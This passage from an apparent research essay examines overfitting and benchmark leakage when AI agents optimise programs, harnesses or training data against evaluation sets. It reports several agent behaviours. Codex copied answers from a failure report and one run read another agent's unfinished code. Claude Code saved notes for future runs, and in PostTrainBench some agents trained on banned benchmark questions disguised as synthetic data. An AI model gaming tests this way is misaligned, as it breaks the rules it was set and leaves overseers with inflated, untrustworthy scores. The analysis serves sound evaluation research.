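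In the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues let the agents optimise on 151 recordings and kept the other 107 for the final score. They removed the answers from the failure report, told both agents about the split and isolated the runs from one another.

| Run | Score on the 151 recordings | Score on the 107 held-out recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
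| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

The memorised verse numbers disappeared after the researchers made four changes at once. The study can't show which change was responsible, though one of them removed the answers that Codex had been copying from the report.

The score of 0.588 comes almost entirely from one recording. Only two of the 107 recordings contained no recitation, so failing to reject one of them added 0.5 to the score. Without that error, the average difference between the two columns is 0.065 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code, which is a small difference for three runs each.

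In its first and third runs, Codex's error was about ten times as high on the held-out recordings as on those it had optimised on. Its programs were still among the best on the held-out recordings, so the extra optimisation did no visible harm there, though most of it brought no improvement.

Some information reached the agents by routes other than the score. In an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run read another agent's unfinished program through a shared version-control database. Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs in its long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts and gave every later run a fresh copy of the files.

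One of the agents' programs now runs in the production application. Askarbekuly and colleagues chose it partly by the held-out scores, so the 107 recordings were a selection batch for that final choice. This probably inflated the program's score only slightly, because there were so few programs to choose from.

### Gains that did not carry over to new tasks

The harness around a language model, which is the software that includes its prompts, tools, memory and control code, can also overfit. Several recent systems have an agent rewrite the harness after reading the results on a set of tasks, then report the final score on the same tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using three language models and changing only the harness.

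When the agent used all 89 tasks to improve the harness and then ran on the same tasks, the average success rate rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues then split the tasks, using 45 to improve the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to test it. The average on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4.

Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the sample is too small to establish that. A success rate of 63% on 34 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points. Comparing two harnesses on the same tasks removes some of the noise, but a real gain of two points could still easily go undetected. The agent also had only half as many tasks to learn from after the split.

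Their comparison with repeated attempts is more convincing. Over five rounds of harness changes, the models solved 79.0% of the 89 tasks at least once, compared with 82.0% in five attempts with the original harness. Most of the apparent gain from changing the harness therefore came from trying five times. A study of generated data needs a similar baseline. If an outer loop tries 100 datasets, the comparison should include the best of 100 datasets from the untuned generator, chosen on the same selection batch and then scored on the same test set.

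### Agents that build training data

PostTrainBench is the closest to the methods in the earlier sections. Each agent received a base language model, a target benchmark, one graphics processor and ten hours to raise the model's score. It could search the web, collect or write training data, and run a script that scored the model on the benchmark. The rules banned training on the benchmark's questions or answers. Another AI agent inspected the code from each run, and any run that broke the rules received the base model's original score.

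An audit of newly tested agents produced 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. Some violations were plain copying. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science benchmark GPQA and repeated them ten times in its training data. Others were harder to spot because the agents presented benchmark questions as artificial examples. Kimi K2.5 described its copies of programming problems as synthetic, and in one case Claude Opus 4.6 renamed the functions but kept the logic and test cases.

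Two agents used the evaluation itself to decide what training data to generate. Claude Opus 4.6 checked which questions the model had failed on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, and generated examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the scoring criteria of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and wrote training data to match. Rank and colleagues count both as contamination, although neither agent copied the questions. Both are leakage by selection with very detailed feedback. A list of which of 500 questions a model failed can contain up to 500 bits of information, far more than a single score, and an agent that reads the questions learns even more.

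PostTrainBench took its final scores from the same benchmark that agents could query during the run. Even agents that obeyed every rule were therefore scored on the batch they had used for selection, and the study cannot show how much this inflated their results. Writing exercises for a model's known weaknesses is still a sensible way to teach it.

Much of the measured improvement was probably real. The best agent's average score was 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models. Rank and colleagues point out that base models often fail by answering in the wrong format, which a little training can fix. Learning the format should help just as much on new questions of the same kind. The small differences between leading agents are less trustworthy, because an agent could rank higher by fitting the benchmark's chance features more closely.

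Newer agents make this kind of search more systematic. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes DataMaster, which explores a tree of ways to prepare the data, and ANDES, which uses diagnostic reports to guide how it generates new data. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares ANDES and other recent agents on the 28 combinations of base model and benchmark in PostTrainBench. If the diagnostic reports come from the benchmark also used for the final score, better agents will also fit that benchmark more closely.

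Bertran and colleagues and Sun and colleagues measured small gaps, which are reassuring mainly for agents that adjust a few generator settings or rewrite a short prompt. Their agents chose among architectures, optimisers and settings, and most of these choices fit into a few dozen tokens. Their selection batches also held at least 2,000 examples outside the stress test. An agent that writes thousands of training examples could store far more detail about a selection batch, as the QR-code experiment showed for a generator steered by hypergradients.

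A modified PostTrainBench could directly measure how much agents inflate a held-out score by searching against it. The organisers would split each benchmark at random, let the agents query one half as often as they liked, and score the finished models on both halves. The difference between the two scores, averaged over many runs, would estimate the inflation.
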